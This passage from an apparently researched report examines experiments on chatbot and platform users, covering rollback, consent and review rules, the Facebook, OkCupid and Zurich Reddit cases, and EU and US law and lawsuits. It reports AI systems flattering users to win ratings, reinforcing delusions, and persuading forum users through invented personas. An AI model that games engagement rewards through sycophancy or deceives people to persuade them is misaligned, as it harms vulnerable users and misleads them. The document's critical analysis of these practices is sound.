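The lower cap prevents most of the harm if the company notices every case, because fewer people join during the delay. It helps much less if the company misses nine cases in ten, because the trial then runs for nearly a year before the company notices a third case. If the company notices no cases, the rule never takes effect. The rule must therefore count an outcome that is independent of the reward. A rule based on ratings or return visits would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, which did well on both.

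The agent can also hand a conversation over to a human. Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a mentor for help instead of trying a dangerous action. This works if the agent or a separate detector recognises when help is needed. However, an agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations will stop asking about flattery once flattery is familiar.

There must also be enough staff to help. By the earlier estimate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one counsellor could speak to 50 of them a week, OpenAI would need 24,000 counsellors. Oralytics enrolled only 79 people, so staff could check everyone's prompts daily.

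### Rollback as a backup policy

If the old version was safe, a rollback protects people who have not yet used the new one. It also stops the new version from doing further harm to those who have. A true backup policy must also return those users to a safe state. Restoring the old software may not do that, and losing the new version may also distress them.

Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER assumes that the backup policy is safe from every state the agent might reach, with an expected cost no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. A company that uses the old version of its chatbot as the backup would therefore need to know how that version affects people who have already used the new one. It usually knows how the old version affected people who had never used the new one, but seldom how it affects someone whom the new one has made dependent or deluded. A moderately agreeable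 chatbot that was harmless to someone before they became deluded may reinforce the delusion afterward.

In some cases a better backup exists. Costello and colleagues reversed a false belief by telling people what had happened and then rebutting the claims. To do the same, a company would need records of who received which messages, a way to reach those people after they leave, and a tested correction. Someone dependent on a chatbot might need to reduce their use gradually or get help from another person.

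A company could test its rollback during the first stage of a release, before the rollback is needed. It could return a random part of the small test group to the old version and follow both parts long enough to see whether the people switched back recover. If they did not, only a few hundred people would have used the new version by the time the company learned that the rollback does not work.

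## Consent, review and law for experiments on users

The dental patients in the Oralytics trial had consented to the research, and an ethics board had reviewed the plan before it began. People who use a chatbot or a recommender rarely get either protection, even when the experiment is risky, because the rules depend mostly on who pays for a study and what it is for.

### What researchers owe the people they study

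In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten conditions for medical experiments. This Nuremberg Code requires voluntary consent, lets subjects quit, and obliges the experimenter to stop if continuing is likely to injure or kill them. In the US, the Belmont Report of 1979 followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors watched men with syphilis for four decades without treating them. The report set out the principles of respect, beneficence and justice, which Bird and colleagues later applied to users. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule turn these principles into procedures.

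Under the Common Rule, researchers normally need *informed consent*, which means explaining the purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and letting people refuse or leave without penalty. An *institutional review board* of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, reviews the plan beforehand and can halt the study later. The board may waive consent if the study carries no more than *minimal risk* and would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell people afterwards what happened.

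Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This baseline has the same weakness as the baselines for preference shifts. If people's feeds already manipulate them every day, a manipulative experiment can look like minimal risk.

Medical trials also require *equipoise*, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Results can end that uncertainty before the trial is over, so an independent committee often monitors the data and can recommend stopping early. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. When there is no real difference between treatments, five checks at the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the committee sets stricter thresholds in advance. The uncertainty also has to be about the subjects' welfare. A company that doesn't know whether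 a false reassurance or an honest warning gets more clicks may still know which is better for the reader.

Most company experiments fall outside the Common Rule. It covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and it defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company's self-funded test of which message sells more subscriptions meets neither condition. Maryland law applies the federal standards to research on people regardless of who funds it. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken that law.

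Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the definition of experimentation is out of date. Companies used to test a product before releasing it, but now they keep software in "continual beta" and watch people use it, so all users become experimental subjects. Taylor objects that regulation still leaves much of the responsibility for safety with these individuals.

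### Three experiments that became public

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people in an experiment described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Facebook left out 10% to 90% of the posts containing positive words from some people's feeds, depending on the person, and did the same with negative words for others. Control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect.

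The effect was tiny, and counting words is a poor measure of mood, since someone may write less cheerfully to match their friends without feeling any worse. The public objected mainly to the lack of consent. Kramer and colleagues had treated agreement to Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, but press reports showed that the company added "research" to the uses listed in the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only the results. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule. Facebook introduced an internal review process later that year.

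A month after the Facebook paper appeared, Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, published a post called *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). The site had taken pairs of people with a compatibility score of 30% and told them it was 90%. The chance that a first message would lead to a real conversation rose from about 10% to 17%, compared with 20% for pairs who really scored 90%. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards. Rudder defended the experiment by arguing that every website runs experiments on its users.

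Facebook had hidden genuine posts, but OkCupid told people something false about each other. The result also shows that a learning agent that chose which score to display, and was rewarded for conversations, would learn to show 90% to everyone, at least until users stopped believing the scores.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The moderators counted 1,783 comments and announced the experiment to members in April 2025. The comments were written as if by ordinary people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter.

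The researchers compared three kinds of comment. A language model wrote the first from the post alone. For the second, another model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their posting history, and the comment used those guesses. For the third, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas. According to a draft summary, the three kinds earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively, against about 3% for human commenters. These figures don't show how much of the success came from the arguments and how much from the invented life stories.

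The safeguards failed at several points. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice was to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators reported that the researchers later added personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. One instruction to the language model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

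The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before an experiment. It initially declined to block publication, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers maintained that they could not have tested persuasion realistically if people had known. The moderators pointed to a less intrusive design, in which OpenAI had its models answer copies of posts from the same forum and asked testers to judge the replies. That design is somewhat less realistic, but it doesn't deceive forum users.

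### The case for testing

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends company experiments by arguing that imposing an untested change on everyone is also an experiment, though nobody learns from it. If a company would otherwise send message B to all 10,000 users, an A/B test exposes only half of them and can show that B is worse. The same reasoning applies to Facebook, which already filtered what people saw in their feeds without anyone knowing the emotional effect. Meyer calls it an illusion to see risk in the test but not in the untested practice.

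In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people are subject to this illusion. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants judged policies in areas such as health care, self-driving cars and poverty relief. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by printing safety steps on doctors' badges or on posters. Separate groups judged using badges for all patients, using posters for all patients, and randomly assigning patients to one or the other. People often found the trial inappropriate even when the groups judging each policy alone found that policy acceptable. Education and scientific literacy made no difference.

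Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn objected that this pattern can arise without anyone disliking experiments. Suppose 20 people in 100 object to the badges and a different 20 object to the posters. Each policy has 80% approval when judged alone. But the trial includes both, so all 40 objectors have a reason to oppose it, and its approval falls to 60%. *Critical Condition* (2020), which reports their own studies of corporate experiments, found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition.

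To test whether people object to experiments themselves or to the policies they compare, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people judge both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, many disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) reported in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* that they did not find the effect more widely. Some people seem to object to experiments as such, but how many depends on the setting and the way researchers ask. Objections to the policies being tested explain much of the remaining disapproval.

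### When the agent invents the versions

All of these studies describe policies that a participant can read and judge. With a learning agent, often nobody has read the versions.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages, ten of them seriously harmful, and tries each on 100 people. Of the 100,000 people in the trial, 1,000 receive a harmful message. Suppose the company would otherwise have picked one of the messages unread and sent it to all 100,000 people. It would have had a 1% chance of picking a harmful one, so the expected number of people receiving a harmful message is also 1,000. In that case the trial adds no risk, and the company learns something. But if an editor would have checked the message first and rejected a harmful one, the trial exposes 1,000 people who would otherwise have been safe.

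So Meyer's argument holds only where the alternative is also untested. This is often true of chatbots, because nobody checks their replies beforehand, whether or not anyone is measuring the results. A company with a chatbot already in use therefore has good reason to compare versions and look for harm. The argument gives much less support to letting an agent try new health messages when a doctor could have written three messages instead.

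It also assumes that the test can detect the harm. If people like the harmful messages and the agent learns from ratings, it may choose one and send it to everyone. The trial is then worse than choosing a message at random, which would have picked a harmless one 99% of the time. Equipoise also fails, because it requires experts to be uncertain about a message's merits, and no expert has seen these messages.

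### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct ban on these harms. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that distort behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

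The law covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it without intending harm. The European Commission recognises in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them. The health app's false reassurance would probably fall under the first ban, because it deceives people into not seeing a doctor.

Other cases are harder. The second ban doesn't list gullibility or emotional dependence, so only the first could cover a chatbot that singled out gullible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained. A regulator would also have to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, which again requires a baseline. A gradual loss of friendships may not involve any single decision.

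The Act also has narrow consent rules for experiments. Articles 60 and 61 let a company test certain high-risk systems on people before putting the systems on the market. A regulator must approve the test plan, and participants must give informed consent. They can leave at any time and have their data deleted. The test normally lasts no more than six months. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This requirement resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's return criterion, but it applies to the system's output, so a bank could meet it by withdrawing a credit decision, whereas withdrawing what a system said in a persuasive conversation would not undo its effect on the person.

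These rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit and education. They don't cover an ordinary companion chatbot or video recommender, and A/B tests on a product already for sale are not pre-market tests. Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess risks, including risks to mental well-being, before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact. It does not require consent to each experiment.

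The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, kept both manipulation bans and added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's original proposal would have let companies test more kinds of high-risk products outside official test environments, but would still have required consent. Neither change brings everyday experiments on chatbot users under the consent rules.

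### State law in the United States

American states have mostly regulated how chatbots treat people in danger. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for suicidal users, give minors extra protections and, from 2027, report annually to the state. It also allows people injured by a violation to sue.

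Neither law limits what a company may use as a reward in training its chatbot or how it may experiment on users. An early version of the California bill would have restricted giving users unpredictable rewards and similar features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. An operator can therefore show every required reminder and still train its chatbot to increase return visits.

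In a letter of 9 December 2025, a group of state and territorial attorneys general told 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that their support for innovation did not extend to using residents as "guinea pigs". The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) lists 42 signatories, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They attributed sycophancy to the training loop, warning that giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model validate doubts and fuel anger.

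The letter listed 16 changes and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. It asked them to test for sycophantic and delusional output before release, notify users who received such output, recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous output, and keep safety decisions separate from efforts to increase revenue. Notifying users matters most for reversing harm, because a rollback alone can't do that. The letter has no legal force, but its signatories warned that failure to act might break existing state laws.

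### The subpoena and the lawsuits

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The documents it seeks include records on user engagement and retention, minors, seniors and "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously, would respond constructively and already had measures to protect users (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*).

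A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that a company did anything wrong. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) interprets this one as a test of whether trained flattery can count as deceiving consumers. The subpoena could also reveal facts that outsiders lack. Public knowledge of OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update comes from the company's own posts and from employees who talked to reporters.

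The Florida Attorney General filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. That ratio is weak evidence of flattery on its own, because "yes" may often have been the right answer. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists as under deliberation.

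On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that it worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

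OpenAI responded that it had built protections for young users and would continue to improve them. In a fuller statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company mentioned parental controls and break reminders, conceded that no system can be perfect, and called for policies that apply to the whole industry.

Eight U.S. states that sued OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas, which sued on 23 October, wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. Of the states' requests, this is the most like ethics review. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to reduce risks and is willing to work with states on rules for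 the industry. California sued on 16 November, but its suit concerns safeguards in AI development more than experiments on users.

Most of these claims rest on consumer protection law, which only partly fits the problem. States can use it to punish a company for telling parents that a chatbot is safe when it isn't. A company that made no such promise would be harder to accuse of deception, even if it ran the same experiments. States can also pursue unfair practices, but they generally have to show that the product caused, or was likely to cause, a substantial injury, which is difficult, as the chat logs and hospital records described earlier show.

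A private lawsuit over the death of a young man called Amaurie challenges the practice of experimenting on users. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports his family, alleges that OpenAI's strategy was to release powerful products to the public and learn from what happened, and that his death was a foreseeable result. If a court accepted that argument, a company could be liable for using a release as a safety test.

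### Review boards for user experiments

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up small internal ethics boards to review studies of their customers. Facebook later used a somewhat similar process, in which managers referred sensitive projects to a group of employees with expertise in law, policy and ethics (Jackman and Kanerva, *Evolving the IRB*, 2016).

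A large company could manage to review all its experiments on users, although their number is the usual objection to review. A five-person board that spent half an hour on each of Google's 10,000 experiments a year would need 25,000 hours of work, equivalent to about 15 full-time employees. Most experiments concern details such as the colour of a button, and a short questionnaire could clear those without a meeting.

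A board cannot read every reply a learning agent will try, so it would have to approve limits. It could review the reward, the actions the agent may vary and the people the agent must leave alone. It could also require a measure of outcomes that is independent of the reward, a cap on exposure, a stopping rule and a way to reach people who need a correction. Any change to these would need a new review. The Zurich researchers reportedly changed their method after the committee had seen the plan, and the GPT-4o update included a new reward based on users' ratings. A company may regard a new reward as routine engineering, even though it can change what the chatbot tries on hundreds of millions of people.

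The board would also need the power to say no. Zurich's committee could only advise, and OpenAI released its update even though some expert testers had doubts. An internal board depends on the company, and its decisions may reduce the company's revenue. Outside experts are more independent, but they need information that only the company has. Proposals published by Georgetown Law (2025) would require companies to disclose some of this information, including controlled comparisons of chatbots with short and long memories, and tests of whether long sessions make a chatbot more sycophantic. The attorneys general asked companies to let outside researchers test systems before release and publish the results without needing the company's permission.

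Whether an experiment needs review should depend on its risk to users. If only published studies needed review, companies could avoid it by keeping their results secret. Facebook drew criticism because its researchers published their results, while similar tests elsewhere went unnoticed.

A board also cannot rely on consent alone. Nobody can tell users in advance what an adaptive agent will say, so they can consent at most to its limits. The right to leave means little to someone who has become dependent on the chatbot. People who never use the chatbot, such as the relatives with whom Eugene Torres cut ties, also bear some of the risk, but they have no chance to consent.
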